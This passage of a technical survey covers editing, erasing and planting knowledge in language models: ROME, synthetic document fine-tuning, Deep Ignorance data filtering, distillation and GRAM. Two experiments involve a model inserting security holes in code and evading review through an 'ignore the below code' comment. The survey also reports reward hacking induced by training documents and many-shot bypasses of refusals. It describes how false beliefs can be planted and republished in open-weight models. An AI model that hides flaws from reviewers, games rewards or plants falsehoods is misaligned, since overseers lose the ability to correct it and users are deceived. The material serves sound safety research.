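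Some of that recovery may come from inference, because a text about baseball can help a model guess other things about baseball, whereas the facts in Deeb and Roger's test were unrelated. But PISCES changes only the feed-forward parts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the attention parts seem to store knowledge too, so some of the knowledge very likely survived.

PISCES worked better on concepts for which the autoencoder had found clear features, such as golf and baseball, than on concepts for which it had not, such as uranium. This result is discouraging for safety because uranium is much closer than golf to what a developer would want to erase.

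### What a developer would gain

With precise editing, a developer could correct a model's outdated dose for a medicine within minutes of learning about the error. Unlike a fact placed in the prompt, the correction would also reach people who download the model and run it without a database or the developer's instructions.

An edit like ROME's is also easy to document and undo. The whole change consists of two lists of numbers, Λ and C⁻¹k, so a developer could log every edit and later subtract any that turned out to be wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce a record of which weight change added which fact.

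Current editing methods suit only a small number of isolated facts, provided the developer checks each result and tests the model's general abilities afterwards. When a fact has many consequences, putting it in the prompt or a database works better for now. Editing is even less suited to a dangerous subject such as virology, which involves thousands of connected facts.

### Planting falsehoods

The same precision helps anyone who wants a model to give false information. A person could take an open-weight model, change its answers about a medicine or a politician, and publish the altered copy as a helpful new version. Meng and colleagues warned of this when they introduced ROME. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a government or company could use concept erasure for censorship.

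Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, argue that people have largely overlooked the danger. Editing tools are free, cheap to run and effective, and an edit is hard to notice because the model otherwise behaves normally. Model-sharing sites let anyone upload a modified model without verification. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a more ambitious attacker, who wants the false information to affect the model's reasoning over several steps without changing its answers on other subjects.

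ROME's weaknesses also limit attackers. A planted falsehood that doesn't carry over to related facts leaves contradictions that an attentive user might notice, and planting thousands of falsehoods with the older methods would wreck the model. These weaknesses offer limited protection, because one wrong answer about a medicine could be enough to hurt someone, and newer editing methods allow many more changes.

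People could already plant falsehoods by fine-tuning, so withholding editing methods would not remove the danger. Editing takes fewer resources, though, and the change is harder to spot. Working on detection and on models that resist tampering, as Youssef and colleagues recommend, therefore makes more sense than withholding the methods.

ROME's edits leave a trace. In the worked example, the rows added to W are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which are multiples of the same row. The same is true of every ROME edit, however large the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer, but other editing methods may not leave it. A user can also check whether a copy differs from the developer's original file, but every honestly fine-tuned version differs too, and the comparison doesn't show what the changed weights will make the model say.

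## Teaching a model a false belief with synthetic documents

ROME can make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, but the edited model often fails to work out that a visitor would pay in euros. For some safety purposes, a false answer is useful only if the model also reasons from it. A developer who wanted a model to have a wrong idea of how a poison works would need the model to apply that idea wherever it was relevant, including in answers to questions nobody had foreseen.

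Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to teach a model a false belief by imitating pretraining. A language model writes thousands of invented articles, reports and textbook pages that take a false claim for granted, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary web text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the method and tried it on several models in an Anthropic post, *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Six months later, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep the resulting beliefs go in *Believe It or Not*.

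Both teams count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of situations. Wang and colleagues leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

One of the false claims used in both studies is that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). Implanting this claim in a model takes five steps.

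1. The developer writes a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which professional bakers use 450°F. It gives reasons for the practice and says what follows from it.
2. A language model reduces the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, the model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as a textbook or a news article, and then comes up with specific ideas for each kind.
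4. The model writes the documents, checks them against the description and revises them.
5. The developer mixes the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tunes the target model on all of them.

The long description keeps the documents from contradicting one another. For example, another false claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. If the description didn't say whether this changes the length of a year, one document might say it does and another that it doesn't.

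Slocum and colleagues typically used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. Writing them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and about $16 with a cheaper model.

The web pages in the last step address a side effect. A model that has just been trained on 40,000 documents about one subject tends to mention it when it isn't relevant. One model trained on a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in health policy. Slocum and colleagues also put a short tag at the start of every invented document, so that the model would learn to mention the subject mainly after that tag. Together the two measures made stray mentions much rarer, but they were still somewhat more common than before the training.

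The number of documents mattered less than their variety. The model usually adopted the false belief after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though more documents helped with the least plausible claims. When the training set consisted only of paraphrases of the original description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied the claim much less in related reasoning. Variety probably explains much of the advantage that synthetic documents have over ROME, which repeats one association and gives the model no examples of its consequences.

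The size of the change to the weights seems less important. Slocum and colleagues also tried the smallest possible adapter, which changes a weight matrix by a product of two lists of numbers, as a ROME edit does. After ten passes through the documents, it implanted the claims well, although it did much worse after only one.

Whether the documents looked trustworthy hardly mattered. Attributing the claims to famous institutions worked no better than leaving them unattributed. More surprisingly, the models came to believe all but the most absurd claims even when every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The models could recognise the warning when asked about it, but they evidently didn't use it to discount what they were learning. Nothing fully prevented the belief from forming except training on conversations in which the model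 was instructed to pretend that the claim was true.

### Whether the model applies the claim

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They compared the results with those of two methods that need less compute. One was a prompt, the most persuasive of 20 that Claude had written for each claim. The other was AlphaEdit, the successor to ROME designed to preserve other facts.

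They then gave the models tasks that depended on the claim but didn't state it. For the cake claim, they asked for smart-oven software, heat-safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

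The models that had read the documents usually applied all but the most absurd false claims in all three kinds of work. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. The prompt did about as well on the related questions. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and adding many more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help.

The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which can only replace one short answer with another. To use it, Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into single sentences, such as one changing the best temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F. Some of those sentences were too long for AlphaEdit to handle well, while shorter ones lost the context that connected them. Still, this limitation makes AlphaEdit a poor choice for implanting a connected story.

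Some of the apparent reasoning may also be recitation. One false claim was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match the Fibonacci sequence, a series of numbers found in flower petals and shells. When asked to estimate the tuition income of courses that combine psychology and finance, the model cited the invented research as a reason why universities had created such courses. But its calculation, which multiplied 14 courses by 68 students by a fee, did not visibly depend on that research. The judge could count this answer because it fits the false claim, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning than an estimate that changed because of the claim. The gravity claim gives better evidence because it changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

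Smaller models seem to have trouble extending a false belief to related questions without also changing unrelated beliefs. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a model with three billion weights changed its related beliefs as expected but also changed unrelated ones. A model with eight billion weights kept its unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always extend the false one to related questions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a comparable pattern for political opinions that models learned from conversations. The effect was weaker on questions further from the training subjects but still appeared on a separate test of gender bias.

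### Which claims took hold

Plausibility made the biggest difference. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four classes:

| Class | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold on every kind of test |
| False but conceivable events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold, though the strictest test detected some |
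| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Took hold in behaviour, but the strictest test detected them |
| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Took hold in some situations and failed in others |

The first row shows the least impressive result. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted the belief that these events hadn't happened. Even an unaltered model often found the false version more likely.

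Implanting a false claim generally worked better when the claim was more plausible to the model beforehand. On most of the tests, the probability that the unaltered model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in success. That figure is rough because it comes from only 24 claims, but a developer could use the probability to guess which falsehoods are worth trying.

The gravity claim is the clearest example of a partial belief. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and the model used that law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it one description of each law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. A developer who tested it only with physics problems would have thought the implant had worked.

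### Whether the belief survives a challenge

People sometimes drop a belief as soon as someone asks them to think about it. Slocum and colleagues put pressure on their models in several ways:

- They told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles.
- They showed it a text containing the implanted claim and asked what was wrong with the text.
- They had a second model argue against the claim for four rounds of conversation.

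The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the models trained on the documents mostly kept it, unless it was one of the obvious falsehoods. In the debates, the trained models often argued back using details from the invented documents. One had been trained to believe that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, which they in fact rejected. When the other model objected that such a narrow result was unlikely to have had such immediate effects, the trained model attributed the victory to high turnout in rural counties.

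Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently reduce belief in the false claims either. The team implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to reason at greater length and look for contradictions. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. One answer about cakes mentioned the common advice of 350°F but still ended with the implanted figure of 450°F.

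This may reflect how models reason more than how firmly they hold the belief. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training in reasoning gives models little practice in questioning what they already believe. If developers start to train that skill, the implanted beliefs could become much less stable. In the model families the team tested, larger models held the false beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones, but these were all models from 2025 or earlier.

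Implanted beliefs held up less well against outside evidence. In one test, a simulated web search returned a full and accurate description of the facts, and the model's belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. An unaltered model was persuaded of the false claims nearly as easily when the search returned the false description, so the result partly reflects how readily these models accept what they read. The cause makes little difference to a developer, because a model that can browse the web will eventually find information that contradicts the implanted belief.

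### Whether the model represents the claim as true

A model could behave as if it believed a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They used general-knowledge questions for training, then applied the probes to the implanted claims. For example, an implant passed if the probe classified "cakes bake at 450°F" as true and "cakes bake at 350°F" as false.

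Most claims passed the probe test, except the obvious falsehoods. But claims the model had received only in a prompt also passed, and those were the ones it dropped under pressure. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief. The probe may detect what the model is treating as true at that moment.

In a harder test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and also included 20 true facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. If planted falsehoods share anything that distinguishes them from real knowledge, such a probe has a good chance of finding it.

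The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the events set after the end of the training data and three of the five conceivable events set before it. A probe trained on more subjects might also catch some of these.

A detectable difference between planted and real facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the planted ones. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on a signal for how normal a statement seemed. But a reliable difference is enough to sort planted facts from real ones, whatever its cause.

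### Burying hazardous facts among false ones

The most ambitious use of the method depends on that sorting problem. Roger has proposed teaching a model false facts as a possible way to erase knowledge. A model that has learned both true and false accounts of a dangerous subject, and can't tell which is which, is almost as useless to an attacker as one that knows nothing about it.

Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and for each step the model has learned one false version that it can't distinguish from the true one. If it picks between the two at random at each step, it gets the whole procedure right on average once in 1,024 attempts. The protection is much weaker if the attacker can check each step separately, because they then need at most ten corrections.

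Wang and colleagues tried a simple form of this by training Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about how to make ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and how to break into a laboratory that handles the most dangerous germs. The model still refused direct requests for help. When the researchers got past the refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of a model complying, the model almost always gave the false information, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe containing orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint.

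That recipe wouldn't hurt anyone, but nobody would believe it. An attacker who gets an absurd answer knows to look elsewhere or ask again, so a useful falsehood has to convince the person as well as the model.

The training also seems to have weakened the refusals a little. An automated attack that failed against the original model succeeded against the altered ones, though it produced only false information. The altered models scored slightly worse on a general test of refusing harmful requests (0.90, compared with 0.96 for the original). Their general abilities stayed about the same, and the models with false beliefs about ricin and methamphetamine scored no lower on college chemistry questions.

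None of this shows whether the true instructions were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger had already tried the simplest version of the idea, which is to train the model on wrong answers. For a question about when the World Health Organization was founded, the model might be trained on 1946, then 1947, then 1949. This method failed their retraining test on facts from pretraining.

The failure doesn't settle whether invented documents would also fail, because three contradictory sentences give a model no coherent alternative to believe, while 40,000 consistent documents do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true information might survive in the weights. They suggest a stricter test of training the model to tell its real beliefs from the implanted ones and seeing whether it still fails.

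The harder probe test comes closest to this so far, and its result is discouraging. The probes detected the technical falsehoods about Roman concrete, and facts about making a toxin resemble those much more than they resemble a golfer's career decisions. Someone with the weights of an open model could train a similar probe on facts they had already checked and use it to sort the rest into true and false. For a model that stays on a company's servers, false facts could still add another layer of suppression. One advantage they have over noise or refusals is that an attacker who gets through may not realise the answer is wrong.

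### Test models and traps

Researchers who study misaligned AI often build a flawed model on purpose to test whether their tools can find the flaw. Synthetic documents let them choose what the model believes about itself or its situation, so they know in advance what the tools should find. One team combined synthetic documents with further training to give a model a hidden bad habit, then asked other teams to find it.

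Slocum and colleagues found a weakness in such exercises. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model often named the implanted one, probably because the documents had described the claim as surprising. An investigator could pass the test just by asking this question and learn nothing about finding real flaws. Slocum and colleagues recommend that the documents present the claim as unremarkable.

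The method is closest to ready for this use, because a test model only has to hold its belief for the length of an experiment and the public doesn't rely on its answers. Researchers have also used the technique to change how models behave. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, changed how often a model cheated on its tasks by training it on texts about such cheating. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that discuss the models' intended values, with the aim of teaching them something their developer sincerely means.

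An implanted false belief could also help reviewers catch a misbehaving model. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security holes in the code it wrote for users. They also taught it the false claim that human reviewers always skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments, even though it could recognise the claim as false when asked to consider it. A reviewer could have used the comments to find the security holes.

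This is weak evidence about real deception. The model was following an instruction to deceive, and putting the false claim in the prompt also worked, without any training. Using the documents would be worth the effort only against a model that didn't treat its prompt as reliable, and the experiment didn't include one.

### What lying to a model could cost

Roger co-authored Wang and colleagues' post, but he has also set out three objections to teaching models false facts. One is that ordinary users may receive the false information. The trial on dangerous subjects partly addresses this, because the model still refused direct requests and gave the false instructions only after an attack. But a doctor treating a poisoning may have good reason to ask how the poison works, and a model that has learned a false account could give it to her. The stray mentions of Relyvrio also suggest that an implanted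 claim can turn up unexpectedly. The risk is smallest for details that have no legitimate use, and it grows quickly as the falsehoods extend to ordinary biology.

Roger's second concern is that people could catalogue the falsehoods. They could ask the same question many times, check the answers against an outside source, and publish a list. Every copy of a model has the same false beliefs, so one list would work against all of them. Developers could change the falsehoods in each new version, but they would have to write new documents and repeat the tests, and an open-weight model would keep its old falsehoods permanently.

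His remaining objection is that an AI that knows its developer plants false beliefs during training has less reason to trust the developer's promises. Some researchers want to make deals with an AI, for example by compensating it in some form for admitting that its goals differ from its developer's. Such an offer can work only if the AI believes it, and an AI that knows about the planted beliefs might wonder whether its confidence in the developer's honesty is one of them.

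Wang and colleagues share this worry. They are also concerned that current models often express discomfort at the idea of learning false information, since it is an open question whether such preferences deserve moral weight. They advise caution about using the method outside research, and recommend that a developer who uses it on a widely deployed model announce the decision publicly and tell the model that it has had such training, but not which beliefs are false.

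A developer could be open about using this technique and still make a model believe false claims, at least with models like those Slocum and colleagues tested. Before giving a model the false documents, they trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of the post that describes the technique. In another test, they pasted the post into the prompt. Belief in the false claims didn't fall in either case.

It is harder to say whether openness would preserve trust. If a developer told a model, for instance, that the only false material in its training concerned one branch of virology, the model would have less reason to doubt everything else. But the model would also have to trust that statement, which would come from the same developer through the same kind of training. Restricting the practice to research models limits the damage only if a deployed model can tell that it isn't a research model.

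## Leaving hazardous text out of training: the Deep Ignorance models

Unlearning and planted falsehoods are both applied to a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and much of that knowledge can remain afterward. The main alternative is data filtering, which leaves the material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. But a developer has to choose what to leave out before an expensive training run, and can't use filtering to fix an existing model.

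In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested filtering on larger models than other public studies had used. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, one on all the text and the others on versions without most of the material related to biological weapons.

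The team trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture chosen for quality. Half of that mixture was web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice tasks. The team did its pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, which helps explain why few people outside large companies run such experiments.

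### A word list and a classifier

The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data without further checks. About 92% of the web documents passed this way.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates the probability that each contains hazardous material. The filter removes a document if the estimate is above about 1%.

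The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final mixture. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but used both stages on the final mixture, removing 5.0% of it.

Much of the removed text was harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the word search caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That proportion was probably much lower on the web, where hazardous documents are rarer. A filter that removed only documents the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be hazardous took out just 0.9% of the web documents. Even the weak filter discarded a news report about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a discussion of how to protect software from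 copying.

Filtering was cheap. With both stages applied to all the data, the ratio of computation was

filtering ÷ training = (2.62 × 10²⁰) ÷ (3.14 × 10²²) = 0.83%

This percentage leaves out the word search, which runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation. The percentage should be smaller for larger models, because the classifier processes each document only once, regardless of the size of the model trained on it.

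### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions to measure hazardous knowledge, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right. The team therefore made two harder versions. One leaves out the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a reply.

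The results before any attack, as percentages, were:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but better on multiple choice. Corrected for guessing, the weakly filtered model's multiple-choice score was 12%, half that of the unfiltered model. Methods that protect an unfiltered model after training lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did.

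General ability hardly changed. The higher average with the weak filter comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so the increase may be due to chance variation in training.

The unfiltered model had limited knowledge of hazardous biology. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. Filtering out a small model's shallow knowledge may be easier than keeping hazardous knowledge out of a frontier model, which trains on far more documents and can learn more from any hazardous ones the filter misses.

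The filter was also designed around the test. A language model compiled the word list from RMU's forget set for biology, which includes the papers behind the WMDP questions. A dangerous subject that those papers don't cover could be missing from both the filter and the test.

It is also unclear how much ordinary virology the filtered models lost. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology separately with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP. RMU did the most damage in virology. The filter also removed ordinary medical papers, including ones on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, so the models probably lost some ordinary virology.

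### Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens

The best argument for filtering is that the filtered models were hard to teach the missing material afterward. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the papers behind WMDP for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The longest run in ten earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks was 3,000 steps.

Deep Ignorance compares the filtered models with two protected versions of the unfiltered model. One used circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. The other also had extra training against attacks on the activations. The filtered models held out better than both. The team estimates that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing protections added after training.

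Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A hospital could therefore remove the protection by accident if it downloaded a model protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned it on its own harmless documents.

The filtered models were less resistant to one type of attack, which disturbs the model's activations while it is answering. This attack raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but had little success when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it helped the models exploit the format of the questions more than it gave them knowledge.

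Three hundred million tokens is still only about 0.05% of what each model had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. But they expect good data to be harder to get, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000. That figure overstates an attacker's costs, because it also covered exam questions that an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Their argument is stronger for truly dangerous instructions, which an attacker might need experts to collect or write.

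The team also tried combining filtering with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the WMDP papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with obvious nonsense about basic cell biology. They added the rewritten papers to the last part of training. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the scores on hazardous biology. One possible reason is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the models had no coherent false account to learn. Wang and colleagues had avoided this problem by writing all their documents from one detailed description.

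### Why missing knowledge is harder to bring back

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed with very small models why hidden knowledge returns so easily. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages. To measure how far apart the two were, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

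KL = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

P is the probability that the English-only model gives to each possible next token, and Q is the probability given by the model trained to copy it. The sum is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Training brought the sum close to zero, so the bilingual model handled Korean as badly as a model that had never seen the language. Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only one.

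They then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

This suggests that unlearning would remain fragile even with far more precise methods. The bilingual model copied the best possible example almost perfectly, yet its weights still contained much of what it needed for Korean.

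In Deeb and Roger's retraining test, a model retrained on some of the facts it had unlearned also recovered others, because unlearning had only hidden them. A model trained on filtered data has no hidden facts to recover, so an attacker has to find documents that contain the missing facts and train the model on them.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

The third model in the Korean experiment shows why distillation, or training a new network to copy an unlearned one, could make erasure last. It learned to behave like the English-only model without reusing any weights that had stored Korean.

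Lee and colleagues tried distillation after three unlearning methods, including RMU. The distilled model was always harder to retrain than the model it had copied, and sometimes almost as resistant as a model trained only on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had worked poorly. In the arithmetic test, RMU left a model that solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones. The best method left a model that solved 1.3% of the unwanted problems and 80% of the wanted ones.

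Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's own weights and then repairs the model by distillation. Each weight changes as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and then gains 0.06 times a random number. If α and β are both 1, nothing remains of the old weights and the network starts afresh. A higher α makes the erasure harder to reverse, but repairing the model takes longer.

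At its strongest setting, UNDO produced models that resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much compute as training from scratch, and the team had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted. These figures come from experiments with Korean and arithmetic on language models with only 100 million weights.

UNDO's results on WMDP were less impressive. It made unlearning harder to reverse in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods balanced safety and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

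For a model that a developer hasn't trained yet, filtering looks like the better choice. UNDO takes most of the compute of a second training run, while O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the compute for the first. The Deep Ignorance filter processed more than 400 million web documents. If a developer can tolerate many mislabelled documents, this makes for a strong reply to Lee and colleagues, who consider it impractical to check all the training data.

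Distillation is more attractive for a company that already plans to copy a large model into a smaller one to save on running costs. The company can apply unlearning to the hazardous subject before making the copy, at little extra cost. This protects only the smaller model, so the company still has to guard the original.

### Giving the knowledge back in the prompt

Filtering's biggest weakness, which erasure shares, is that a user can paste the missing facts into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. The filtered models answered each question with and without the abstract. They did well with the abstract, as did the unfiltered model.

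The result shows that the models could find the answer in a passage they were given. The team had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so the test doesn't measure how much a model would help with a long laboratory procedure. Someone who already has the right abstract may not need a model to find one fact in it.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped by stopping the models from using the abstract properly. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Filtering with circuit breaking could therefore help a company that keeps its weights private, but it wouldn't stop a determined person who had downloaded the model.

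In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had argued that this problem affects every form of erasure, even one that perfectly removes the chosen data. They imagine a model that knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes everything about tigers, a user can still tell the model that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the model's knowledge of stripes, but then it would no longer understand zebras.

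In symbols, if M is the original model, M̂ the model after erasure and x a question about the erased subject, the user looks for a prompt such that

M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

The argument is a thought experiment, but the test with abstracts supports it. How much it matters in practice depends on how much information a user has to supply. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but a method for growing a dangerous virus may involve dozens of details, and someone who lacks them may not know which to look for.

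Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will still need to filter what users ask and what models answer. They don't expect this filtering to work perfectly either, and they point out that a refusal can help an attacker by confirming that a particular recipe is dangerous.

### Rebuilding it from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues argue that a capable model could work out missing information for itself, such as how to exploit a security flaw, from basic programming concepts. They also warn that a model that has lost one way of making a harmful chemical may suggest another that uses different ingredients and is harder for safety staff to recognise. They do not measure how often this happens.

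This risk probably differs between subjects. A model that understands a program can often find a flaw in it by reasoning, because everything that causes the flaw is in the code. It cannot as easily work out which mutation helps a particular virus spread, because scientists usually discover such effects by experiment. If so, filtering should protect better in biology than in cybersecurity, where leaving out every useful fact would mean leaving out programming.

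O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies. They believe that filtering works for scientific facts because only a small proportion of documents contain them, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document.

They tested this on two models that another team had trained, each with 1.7 billion weights. One had been trained without toxic and harmful text. When the prompt contained many examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, the filtered model scored 0.85 on a scale of harmful compliance, and the unfiltered model scored 0.67. The models were small, but the result is a reason not to expect filtering to make a model well behaved. A model that has never seen harmful requests may have had less chance to learn to refuse them.

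### Models that can reason and search the web

Web search makes it easier to give a model the missing knowledge, because the model can find and read the right paper itself, and search again if something is missing. A model that reasons at length before answering can also fill some gaps without searching. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that search may undermine filtering when the harmful information is easy to find. Their models could neither search nor reason at length, so their results don't show how much protection would remain in models that can.

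The usual reply is that added time and difficulty still deter some people. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 facts that a filtered model lacks, and a beginner using the model has a 90% chance of finding the right answer for each. If the chances are independent, the beginner gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An expert with a 99% chance for each fact succeeds about 82% of the time. Filtering would then stop most beginners and few experts, which is worthwhile if many more beginners than experts might try.

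This protection could disappear quickly. In the same example, if a better search tool raises the beginner's chance for each fact from 90% to 99%, the beginner does as well as the expert. People can also correct their mistakes and try again.

A company that runs the model itself can block dangerous pages from the search results and watch for suspicious searches. If the model is filtered, the company has more to watch, because the user has to bring in the missing facts from somewhere. Someone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool without the developer knowing, so filtering such a model is most useful for information that is hard to find online or that only an expert would recognise as important.

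### What developers say about their own filtering

Several large developers said in 2025 that they had tried to filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among them, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the models' testing and safeguards.

None of these companies explained precisely what text it removed, how it removed it, how much text this affected or how it checked the result. "Harmful content" can also mean abusive language or sexual material, so a company's statement that it filters such content doesn't show that its models lack knowledge of weapons.

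Companies have a good reason not to publish the documents they remove, because an attacker could use the collection as a reading list. O'Brien and colleagues also kept theirs private, but they published the percentage removed, the cost, the test scores and the models, so that other researchers could try to break the models. A company that keeps its weights private could still publish the first three and let outside testers fine-tune its models under supervision.

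## Removable knowledge modules: GRAM

Filtering leaves every user of a model with the same gaps, so a version that keeps virology knowledge for a vetted laboratory would require a second training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), confines knowledge of each sensitive field to its own module, which the developer can delete for some users and keep for others. AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

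GRAM lets a developer remove a whole field of knowledge from a trained model and put it back, which comes close to adding and erasing knowledge on demand. But it works only for fields the developer chose before training.

### Choosing where the model learns

Ordinary training spreads a model's virology across the network. Gradient routing, the technique behind Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues' *Gradient Routing* (2024), controls which weights a text can change. In its simplest form, it multiplies the change that ordinary training would make to each weight by a number called a mask, which depends on the text:

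actual change to a weight = mask × ordinary change

Suppose training on a sentence about influenza would change a general weight by 0.02 and a weight reserved for virology by 0.03. With a mask of 0 on the general weight and 1 on the reserved weight, only the reserved weight changes. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, summed up this approach to an unwanted capability in a talk on *Gradient Routing*: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." The model still uses all its weights to predict the influenza sentence, so the reserved ones don't have to learn English from scratch.

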